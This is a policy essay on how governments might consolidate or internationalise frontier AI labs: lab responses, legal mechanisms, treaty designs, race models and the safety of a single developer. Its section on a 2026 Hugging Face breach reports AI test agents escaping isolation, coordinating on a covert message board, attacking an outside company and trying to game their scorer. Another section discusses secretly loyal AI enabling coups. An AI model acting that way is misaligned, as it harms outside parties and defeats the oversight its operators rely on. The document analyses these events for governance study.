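jhallard argues that a government could simply wait. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, whereas one in which 15 executives oversee automated research resembles a defence contractor, and Washington has decades of practice at managing those. The last few dozen researchers may prove very hard to replace, so the wait could be long. If it were short, Kirsch's worry would become a practical one for whoever designed the supervised developer. Mass resignation would no longer stop a bad order, and a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, with legal power to block a training run, would have to do so instead.

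## What would labs do if they saw consolidation coming?

A government that waited until it could run a lab without the lab's staff would also give the lab time to prepare. Companies that expect a takeover change their behaviour long before the law takes effect. Venezuela stopped leasing new oil fields to foreign companies in 1958 and took over the industry in 1975. Portillo (2016), in *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs*, estimates what the companies earned on each extra barrel in those years. He concludes that they treated the 1958 order as early notice of nationalisation and planned for a much shorter stay from then on.

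AI labs could respond in four main ways. They could speed up so that any merger would have to start with them, move people or computing power abroad, publish their weights so that there was less to take, or try to win the government's favor by offering shares and cooperation. Very little research deals with AI labs in this position. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how a US national project could bring in other developers as an open question. The best evidence comes from oil companies and banks.

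### When a threat makes a lab hurry

Suppose a lab would earn 60 by releasing a model now, or 100 by first spending six more months testing and improving it. Let s be the chance that the lab is still independent then. If a takeover would leave the owners with nothing, waiting would earn them s × 100 on average, so the lab releases the model now if s is below 0.6.

The lab is also deciding whether to build a data centre for its next model. The data centre costs 50 now and brings in 80 later, but only if the lab is still independent. If s is the probability that the lab stays independent, the expected gain is s × 80 − 50, which becomes a loss when s falls below 0.625.

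| Chance of staying independent | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting | Gain from the data centre | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 100 | 30 | Waits and builds |
| 80% | 60 | 80 | 14 | Waits and builds |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | −10 | Releases now and does not build |
| 20% | 60 | 20 | −34 | Releases now and does not build |

The threat of consolidation can therefore lead a lab to release its current model sooner, with less testing, and to delay the next one. Compensation changes both decisions. If s is 0.5 but the owners expect to be paid 80 for the model in a takeover, waiting is worth 50 + 40 = 90, so the lab waits. If they also expect to get back the 50 they spent on the data centre, building it gains them 15.

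*Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997) uses a more general version of this model, in which the risk of losing a business works like a higher interest rate. With interest at 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of losing the business each year, a dollar due next year is worth 0.9 ÷ 1.05, or about 86 cents, today. It would be worth the same with no risk of loss and interest at nearly 17 percent. Projects that take years to pay off lose the most value.

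### What oil companies did

Bohn and Deacon found that insecure ownership seemed to slow oil extraction, although many economists had assumed that insecure owners would pump as fast as possible. They built an index of how secure ownership was in each country, based on its type of government and its history of political violence. An increase of one standard deviation in security was associated with 46 percent more drilling and 25 percent more production from known reserves. Companies with insecure ownership probably did not want to pay for wells and pipelines they might lose. But cutting down trees takes little equipment, and countries with insecure ownership lost their forests faster.

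The oil results are less certain because the index varies much more between countries than within them. When Bohn and Deacon controlled for fixed differences between countries, the effect of security on oil was no longer statistically significant. Countries with secure ownership may drill more for other reasons. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, where ownership was insecure and risk changed a lot, production rose when risk rose.

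Companies may also hold back investment to protect themselves. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, find that the big oil companies delay investment, production and tax payments where property rights are weak. In theory, a government that expects its largest payments later has a reason to keep its promises until then. A lab could similarly build a promised data centre in stages and make each stage depend on how officials had treated the lab so far.

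A lab is like the forest in that it can release a finished model cheaply, and like the oil field in that the next model first needs a great deal of expensive equipment. Venezuela's oil companies did what the timing model predicts for a lab, raising production while they cut exploration. Many of their highly skilled foreign staff also left. *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"* (Çakır Melek, 2014) finds that output per worker, measured against the American oil industry, averaged about a third less in the five years after the takeover than in the five years before.

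The comparison with oil is imperfect because oil in the ground keeps for decades, whereas a model loses value within months as better ones appear. Labs already have a strong reason to release quickly, so a threat of consolidation might speed up releases less than it sped up pumping in Venezuela. It could affect data centres more, since those take years to pay for themselves.

### Capital flight from France

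François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981 on a promise to nationalise banks and large industrial groups. According to the New Statesman, capital then left the country at two billion francs a day and private companies held back investment. *Paribas, France's Largest Bank, Rocked by Asset Stripping Scandal* (Brooks, 1981) puts the total outflow at $9 billion by about November. At roughly 5.5 francs to the dollar, two billion francs a day would have reached that total in less than a month, so the daily rate can only have held during the worst of the panic. Investors were also reacting to planned wealth taxes, and probably to the risk of a devaluation. But the prospect of nationalisation had moved money before. Time's *Fugitive Francs* reports that hundreds of millions of francs left France ahead of an earlier election, before anyone knew whether the left would win.

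Paribas, a bank with interests in 44 countries, went further. Its chairman, Pierre Moussa, asked the government to let him put the foreign business into a separate company in which the state would hold only 20 percent. Some ministers agreed, but the bill of September 1981 covered the whole bank. By then Moussa had rearranged the ownership of the Swiss subsidiary, which held nearly 40 percent of the bank's foreign assets, and in October a group of friendly investors bought 60 percent of the subsidiary's shares. The finance minister made Moussa oppose the purchase publicly, but as Time's *The bankers' flight back* recounts, it went through before the National Assembly approved the takeovers by 332 votes to 154.

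Moussa said that foreign clients would leave a state-owned bank, and paying shareholders more would not have addressed that concern. Heads of AI labs may also care more about what happens to their company's work than about what its owners are paid.

Paribas mostly moved ownership on paper, and the factories on Mitterrand's list stayed where they were. A lab's weights and researchers are easier to move than a factory, but its data centres are not.

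### Becoming the indispensable leader

Whether a lab invests less, as the timing model predicts, depends on the kind of takeover it expects. If the government seems likely to build the supervised developer around whichever lab is ahead, being ahead becomes more valuable. Suppose leading the merged developer is worth 200 to a lab's executives and owners, and spending another 50 would raise their chance of leading it from 20 to 50 percent. The 30-point increase is worth 60 to them, so they spend the 50.

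In *AI 2027*, the president transfers the trailing labs' chips to the leader. If real labs expected that, each would have a reason to take risks to get ahead, and the trailing labs would have the most to lose by being careful. Chips and electricity limit how much any lab can speed up, so a lab in a hurry might well start by cutting back on testing, which requires no more of either.

### Moving abroad

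A lab might move its headquarters to a friendlier country, or open a large research office or build its next data centre there. Opening an office or building a data centre is easier than moving headquarters. Google DeepMind is already based in London, and OpenAI is a partner in a very large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi.

Leaving the United States altogether would be much harder. The best AI chips need American export licences for many destinations, including Abu Dhabi, and the Commerce Department could require a licence to export model weights too. A lab couldn't take its American data centres with it. American tax law usually still treats a company as American if its existing shareholders keep at least 80 percent of it after the move. A lab that left would still want American customers, and Congress could forbid them to buy from it.

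Most labs also depend on American cloud companies, which have their own relationships with the government. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to a possible way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the government restricted the model in June 2026. The essay suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. A lab planning to leave therefore could not count on its cloud supplier to help or to keep its plans secret.

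### Publishing the weights

A lab could prevent the government from getting exclusive control of its model by publishing the weights, though this would not stop a takeover. Founders who distrusted a state monopoly might want that more than money. The owners would lose a lot of money, because published weights would no longer be legally protected as a secret and the government would owe nothing for taking them. Publication therefore makes the most financial sense for a lab that expects very little compensation, or for one like Meta that earns its money from other businesses.

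If a lab published the weights of a model it was already selling, other people would get its abilities only a few months early. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and critics of Anthropic gave a similar figure for Meta's models in 2026. Publishing a model that the lab had judged too dangerous to sell would add much more to what everyone can already download.

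A few months would matter more if the supervised developer were meant to slow AI down. The published model could remain the best one outside that developer's control for a long time, until a foreign developer caught up, and nobody could recall it. If the merger collapsed a month later, the lab would have given away its main product for nothing. Directors of a listed company would find that risk hard to justify to shareholders, although the founders of Alphabet and Meta have enough votes to keep directors who agree with them.

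Officials could stop a lab from sending its model weights to a foreign office but have no clear power to stop it from publishing them. American export controls generally don't cover information that anyone can freely get, and a Biden-era rule on model weights, which the Trump administration dropped before companies had to comply, exempted open ones. Congress could try to give officials that power, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. The courts might not extend that protection to weights, because people can't read them the way programmers read code.

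Tighter state control can also push customers towards open models, even before any nationalisation. The Cairo Review argues that each increase in the US government's leverage over American labs makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive because customers think the government is less able to interfere with those models.

### Courting the government

A lab that expects consolidation has good reason to stay on good terms with the people who will design it. It might hope to lead the new developer, get better terms for its owners, or persuade officials that they have enough influence over the lab without consolidation. OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 percent stake is consistent with these motives. Townhall describes the offer as an attempt to preempt the kind of pressure the administration had put on Anthropic, but a hostile column can't establish what Altman intended.

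Directors can't give away shares without showing that the company gains something in return. This is easier at a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI than at Alphabet, where a 5 percent stake would be worth far more. Cooperation can also backfire. A lab that makes itself essential to the armed forces gives officials a reason to treat it well, but also a stronger reason to control it.

### What could the government do about it?

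The government could act with very little warning. In a simulation of Venezuela's takeover, Çakır Melek finds that a sudden nationalisation would have cost more at first, because activity would have dropped abruptly, but less in the long run, because the industry would have earned higher profits. However, Portillo points out that the simulated companies adjusted more slowly than the real ones did.

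Congress debates bills in public, so it can hardly surprise anyone. Companies can read in Sanders's bill, for example, which of their assets and shares it covers. The best precedent for combining speed with legislation is from March 1933, when depositors were emptying American banks. Franklin Roosevelt relied on a doubtful reading of a wartime trading law to close every bank in the country and stop gold exports. Three days later, Congress approved what he had done. The nearest modern equivalent of that law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers only property in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use export controls to keep model weights in the country for a while, but would need Congress for anything broader.

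A temporary freeze could stop labs from transferring weights, chips or controlling stakes while Congress debated. Due process normally requires a hearing before the government deprives someone of property, but the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions. In 1974 it let officials seize a yacht without warning, partly because the owner could have sailed it away. In 1993 it ruled that officials normally had to hold a hearing before seizing a house, which can't be moved. By that reasoning, the government would have a better case for freezing weights without a prior hearing than for taking over a data centre without one. Both cases involved drug offences, though, so a court might give a law-abiding lab more protection.

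A freeze on publication would be the most useful part and the hardest to defend in court, because judges are very reluctant to stop people from publishing. In 1979 the US government won a temporary order blocking a magazine article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after another publication printed similar information.

Generous terms would give the owners less reason to fight or to hurry. France offered some shareholders nearly twice what their shares had been worth the day before the election, according to the Multinational Monitor (1981). The offer came after much of the money had left, so it is a poor test of whether announcing generous terms early would work. But if the government promised to pay for whatever a lab owned on the day of the takeover, the lab could build unneeded data centres at taxpayers' expense.

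Treating every lab alike would help most against racing. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources*, a theoretical paper, attributes the mixed effects of ownership risk partly to uncertainty about which companies will lose their access. If all five labs knew that their shares in the developer would be based on their positions a year before they joined, they would gain nothing from a last-minute lead. Congress could set a past date for measuring those positions, as it sometimes does in tax laws to stop people from rearranging their affairs while a bill is pending. The leader would probably object that the date was unfair, and the other labs might invest less once their shares were fixed.

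Short notice conflicts with offering generous and equal terms, because the terms work only if the labs know what is coming and believe it, and short notice works only if they don't know. The case for surprise is strongest for the weights, because a lab could send them away in a day and nobody could get them back. A government could use export controls to hold the weights in place for a few weeks, though the labs would still be free to publish, and debate everything else openly, with the payment terms in the first draft of the bill.

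## How could the companies pass into an international developer?

An act of Congress merging the American labs would not apply to labs in London, Paris or Hangzhou. No international body could order the companies to merge either, because treaties bind the states that sign them and companies obey the law of the places where they operate. Each government would first have to gain authority over the labs on its own territory, by purchase, compulsion or regulation, and could then transfer that authority to the international developer.

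In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, although Congress often approves international agreements by ordinary legislation instead. A treaty can't appropriate money, and many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty also can't override the Constitution, so the labs' owners would keep their right to compensation. It would be safer for them to claim it from the US government than from the international developer, because international organisations usually have some immunity from lawsuits.

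Governments can hand over powers, shares or assets, and European governments have done all three. In 1952 six countries gave the European Coal and Steel Community power to fine companies, approve mergers and limit output in a crisis, but the companies kept their owners. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company now called Urenco. The British and Dutch states each own a third of it, two German utilities share the other third, and a committee of the three governments supervises it. Euratom, the European nuclear community, legally owns the civilian enriched uranium and plutonium in its member states, but companies still use it.

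Handing over powers is the cheapest of these because the state may not have to buy anything. Euratom's arrangement would suit AI less well because model weights are easy to copy.

### Three designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single body with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from large training runs and make cloud companies enforce the ban. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the amount used to train GPT-4, so today it would cover many models far behind the frontier. The consortium would first make systems of existing ability safer, and move on to more capable ones only if that worked.

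The proposal doesn't explain what would happen to the companies, and it sets aside political feasibility and legislation. Presumably the labs would keep their offices and older products while MAGIC hired their researchers. If MAGIC also wanted their model weights, someone would have to buy them.

Belfield's plan is more gradual. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would build one very large cluster together. He models this on the F-35 fighter, which a private contractor builds for the United States and several partner countries, with better terms for those that pay more. The United States would make most decisions. In the most likely version, allies would have no formal vote, but they could complain or leave.

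The partnership would begin with one pilot model. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Private labs would then join without an outright ban, because they could no longer keep up alone. But Google designs its own chips, so a deal with Nvidia would not be enough to bring in Google. The partnership would also need control over what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, makes for Google.

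The third option leaves national developers separate and puts them under common inspection. Belfield describes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which countries that comply would get access to advanced chips. Inspectors could check reports of how data centres use their chips, or send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. Under this option, companies would be consolidated only within countries that had merged their own labs.

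| | MAGIC | Allied partnership | Separate developers under inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs and bans outside training; the US and China might lead | The US and democratic allies | Any state that accepts inspectors, China included |
| Ownership | Member states support it jointly; no shareholding specified | Companies stay private and help pay for the cluster | Unchanged |
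| Location of compute | One guarded site, perhaps in Singapore, or fewer than ten linked labs | One cluster in the US | In each country, on registered chips |
| Control of weights | The consortium keeps them and shares vetted results | The partnership keeps them and sells access, or lets licensed national bodies hold copies | Each developer keeps its own |

### A draft treaty with shares and votes

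Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents a tentative, unfinished plan that fills in much of what the other plans leave open. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that refrained from frontier training, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent.

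The labs would work as contractors, which would avoid most of the cost of buying the companies. The organisation would own the models the labs made for it, but the draft has no clause on the models the labs already own. Members would need the organisation's approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. The largest runs probably use more than that now, so a lab that didn't win a contract would have trouble staying at the frontier.

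A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, but the draft treaty text mentions only the two-thirds vote. Companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only the other 77 percent counted, the American share of the vote would be 52 ÷ 77, or about 68 percent, which is just over two-thirds. Under the draft text, the United States could then make major decisions alone too, so the requirement for six founders needs to be in the treaty.

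Forethought also wants to protect the other founders against an American takeover of the project. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down any data centre. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. That would protect a stored model better than one in use, because chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run it.

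### Labs that fall under several governments

Neither Britain nor the United States could hand over all of Google DeepMind alone. The United States has authority over Alphabet and the American data centres, and Britain has authority over the headquarters and the people who work there. British ministers can block or set conditions on a change of control over an AI company on national security grounds.

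Parliament could also nationalise the London business, perhaps for less than an American court would award. In 1986 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the terms on which Britain had nationalised aircraft and shipbuilding companies, although the former owners complained that they had received only a fraction of the companies' value. But the researchers could resign, and Britain might immediately lose access to Google's chips. The British and American governments would do better to pass matching laws. Under British law, employees usually transfer to the new owner when a business changes hands, though they can refuse.

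Mistral would be cheap to buy, but persuading it to join would be hard. Investors valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025, when the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder. Much of its appeal to European customers is that it isn't American, so France would have little reason to put it into a project that Washington controlled. Forethought leaves France out of the founders, while Belfield names it as a possible partner. MAGIC's training limit would have banned Mistral's largest model of 2024, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but Forethought's treaty would have allowed it. Mistral has also published the weights of many of its models, which a treaty could not recall.

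A developer that buys a lab may not own the data centres in the Gulf where the lab's models run. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is building a data centre in the United Arab Emirates that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. A developer that acquired OpenAI would inherit a contract for computing power on land the Emirates control. The United States could refuse to license more chips, but it couldn't easily retrieve those already there. Any plan to concentrate training in one place would therefore need the Emirates to sign an agreement, or at least to accept inspectors. Belfield proposes withholding advanced chips from countries that set themselves up as unregulated "compute havens". That threat would work best on countries that had not yet stockpiled chips.

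### China steers its labs without owning them

DeepSeek belongs mainly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Alibaba has shareholders around the world, but they own a Cayman Islands company that controls parts of the Chinese business through contracts. A foreign developer that bought those shares would still need Beijing's consent to control Alibaba's AI lab.

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to nationalise such companies because it can already influence them through party channels, model registration, data rules, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could simply take them over, but that might drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs who made the labs useful. Beijing might use harder measures if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, or during a crisis over Taiwan, but even then it would probably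 start with tighter licensing and direct instructions.

This is a good reason to expect little formal nationalisation in China, but control without ownership would both help and hinder the creation of an international developer. Beijing could probably get its labs to stop a training run or admit inspectors faster than Washington could, since American companies would go to court. But a government that directs labs without owning them would have to acquire shares before it could contribute them to a merger. Foreign governments would also find private instructions to companies much harder to verify than a published law or a register of shareholders.

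A merger between American and Chinese companies would also require each side to show the other its best methods. Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage. Hausenloy and colleagues would reduce that risk by letting states join the ban on training outside the international developer without getting access to its most sensitive research. Their proposal would also ask China to give up its own frontier models in return for a promise to share the benefits.

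Common inspection would require much less trust than a joint developer. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested an international body modelled on the atomic agency that might include China, a suggestion the Cairo Review considers important. The Cairo Review also warns that each government tends to see the other's growing control over its labs as preparation for military use. An American merger could therefore push Beijing towards taking over Chinese labs, which it has so far avoided.

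### What the US–China dialogue covers

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI. The previous round was in May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. American officials kept chip export controls out of those talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

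At their September summit, the two presidents agreed on an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes.

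Bessent has named AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible topics. Before the November talks in Shenzhen, he said the two sides would also share good practice in testing advanced models and discuss how to keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

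None of these topics involves joint development, ownership of the labs or limits on training. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a system for reporting incidents but no broader agreement on governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Such reporting would be useful groundwork for common inspection, but it would fall far short of admitting foreign inspectors because each government would still decide what the other learns.

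### Should the United States merge its own labs first?

Merging the American labs first would make an international transfer much simpler. Foreign governments could negotiate with one developer instead of five companies, and American courts could deal with the owners' claims separately. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect national bans to come first and later become the basis for a treaty.

The objection is that a government that owned the leading developer would have less reason to share it. The United States shut out its wartime partners, Britain and Canada, once it had the bomb. In June 1946 it proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic work. But it wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. Meanwhile, Congress had created a national monopoly through the Atomic Energy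 Act. The Act provided that a later international agreement would override it, but no agreement ending American control followed. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of war as high if the United States races ahead with a national project.

The best precedent is satellite communications. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to handle the American part of an international satellite system. Two years later Comsat joined Intelsat, a new international organisation, with 61 percent of the shares. Despite that majority, it accepted new terms in 1973 that capped any member's vote at 40 percent, and its stake had fallen to roughly a quarter by the 1980s. Intelsat kept this form until its privatisation in 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercial system together.

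The United States needed partners for satellite communications, because a telephone call to France requires a ground station in France, but it didn't need them to keep nuclear weapons. AI falls in between, since a national developer could run its models without allies but would need TSMC's factories and ASML's machines for new chips. Forethought therefore wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, and lists withholding chipmaking equipment among the threats they could make. Belfield doubts that they could hold out for long, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China.

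The allies would have the most bargaining power before an American merger, while Washington still wanted their money, staff and chips. If Congress merged the labs first, it could put the allies' shares in trust on the same day and set a date for handing them over. A later president who wanted to keep the shares would then need a new law.

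## Would one supervised developer be safer than several?

The safety argument for a single developer is much the same whether one government or several supervise it. Competition makes labs hurry, and a single developer would not have to hurry. A state could guard model weights better than companies can, and officials could supervise one organisation more easily than five.

### Why competing teams cut corners

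*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Here e measures the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

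If no team knows how capable it is, each weighs what it would gain and lose by cutting its safety by a small amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when safety, s, is µ/(en), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if it exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if teams choose complete safety.

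The table applies the formulas with e = 1. A higher µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners helps less.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Having more teams usually increases the danger, and so does more information about their capabilities. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

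Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and their formula also supports the less drastic measure of reducing enmity between teams. When no team knows its capability, halving enmity reduces the risk of disaster as much as halving the number of teams. With five teams and µ = 2, halving enmity cuts that risk from 60 to 20 percent. Labs that agreed to share the benefits of success might achieve some of this reduction without merging.

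The model can't show that a lone developer would be safe, because its assumptions guarantee that result. In the model, complete precautions are always available and always work, and a team without rivals has no reason to choose anything less. In reality, nobody knows which precautions would be enough for a very capable system. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If trailing labs can cause one too, the case for having fewer labs is stronger.

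Finally, rivals in the model only give a team reason to be less careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that real competition can also reward care, because labs can publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, examine each other's systems, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

### Would a single developer take its time?

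Merging the American labs would still leave foreign rivals. If five American labs merged while one Chinese lab kept racing, the model would have two teams instead of six. The United States and China might be much more hostile to each other than OpenAI and Anthropic are, but in the simplest version of the model, enmity between teams would have to triple to cancel the benefit of the merger.

A merger might also lengthen the American lead, and a leader with more time can be more careful. Forethought therefore thinks pooling compute could reduce racing even though it would speed up American development at first. But China might merge its own labs in response and close the gap. A government that created the developer to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause when the AI became dangerous.

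State funding could make the haste worse. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed much of the project's incautious pace on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

Barnett and Scher compare a US project that races for dominance with private development under light regulation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. They rate the risk of misuse as lower under the project, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models, but the risks of war and a lasting authoritarian regime as higher. These ratings are their own judgement and don't cover a US developer that Congress set up to go slowly.

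### Could a state protect the weights better?

Companies probably need government help to stop foreign spies. A RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites found that they may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without it. RAND defines five levels of security, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents read 956 secrets stored in its internal systems and gained administrator access to part of its cloud, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could probably have done the same.

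Governments lose secrets too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and other hackers soon used one of them in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

A single developer would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be a more tempting target, so Forethought expects earlier and more serious attacks. It thinks a merger would do more to keep model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which would have a stronger motive to steal them. The government could also provide or require strong security at several labs without merging them.

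### Is one organisation easier to supervise?

With one developer, officials could set a single danger threshold for pausing work, and nobody could object that pausing would let a careless rival get ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it.

A supervisor with only one developer to watch may come to depend on it for experts, test results and the models the government itself uses. Boeing has been the only American maker of large airliners since it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had delegated such work before the merger, so the lack of an American competitor was at most part of the problem. After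 the second crash, China's regulator grounded the aircraft two days before the American one did, so independent judgement was useful even though the manufacturer was the same.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they turned a file-sharing system into a message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mainly between 11 and 13 July. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

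OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives little direct evidence that competition caused the failure, in which AI agents breached Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. The company already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Pressure from rivals might explain why nobody had extended the monitoring, but the company's account doesn't establish that. OpenAI later paused some of its training, at what it called significant cost, without a binding agreement that other labs would do the same.

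There is more evidence of weak private control. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. METR and Redwood examined the events at OpenAI's request, and Forlini reports that OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July. A public supervisor could have demanded the earlier records, but a state laboratory might have missed the same signs and then classified the incident.

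The evidence is strongest for a fault in the methods. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by exploiting flaws in their surroundings. The agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Other labs had similar failures. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. A single developer would inherit these methods and have to correct them. It would need to solve the problem only once, but if it failed, every frontier model would share the fault.

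### One mistake, everywhere

If five labs each had an independent 5 percent chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single developer with the same individual risk. But merging the labs would reduce the risk much less if they all used the same flawed method, because their accidents would tend to happen together.

Separate labs can also catch each other's mistakes. If a single developer adopted a faulty safety test, no rival would have a different test that might expose the problem. The failures of 2026 weaken this argument a little, since three labs made similar mistakes before one became public. Losing rivals' checks is still a good reason to maintain outside researchers' access to frontier models after a merger.

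### Who would control the developer?

The most serious objection is that somebody could use the developer to take power. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to obey orders, and enough of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for Forethought, describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove that obstacle:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
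- The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect.
- A few officials could keep the most powerful systems for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks to themselves.

Consolidation would make exclusive access to advanced AI much easier to obtain, because no other lab would have a comparable system. It would also leave fewer outside experts able to find a secret loyalty in that system. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which is impossible if only one exists. Keeping several labs leaves more executives in a position to try to seize power, but each of them would face rivals with similar technology.

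A single developer could abuse its position without a coup. Competing labs have a strong reason to sell good models cheaply to many people, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself and the government. Forethought suggests a limited developer that would only train base models and test their safety. It would have to share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would restore some competition, but a developer that became powerful enough might ignore the rules.

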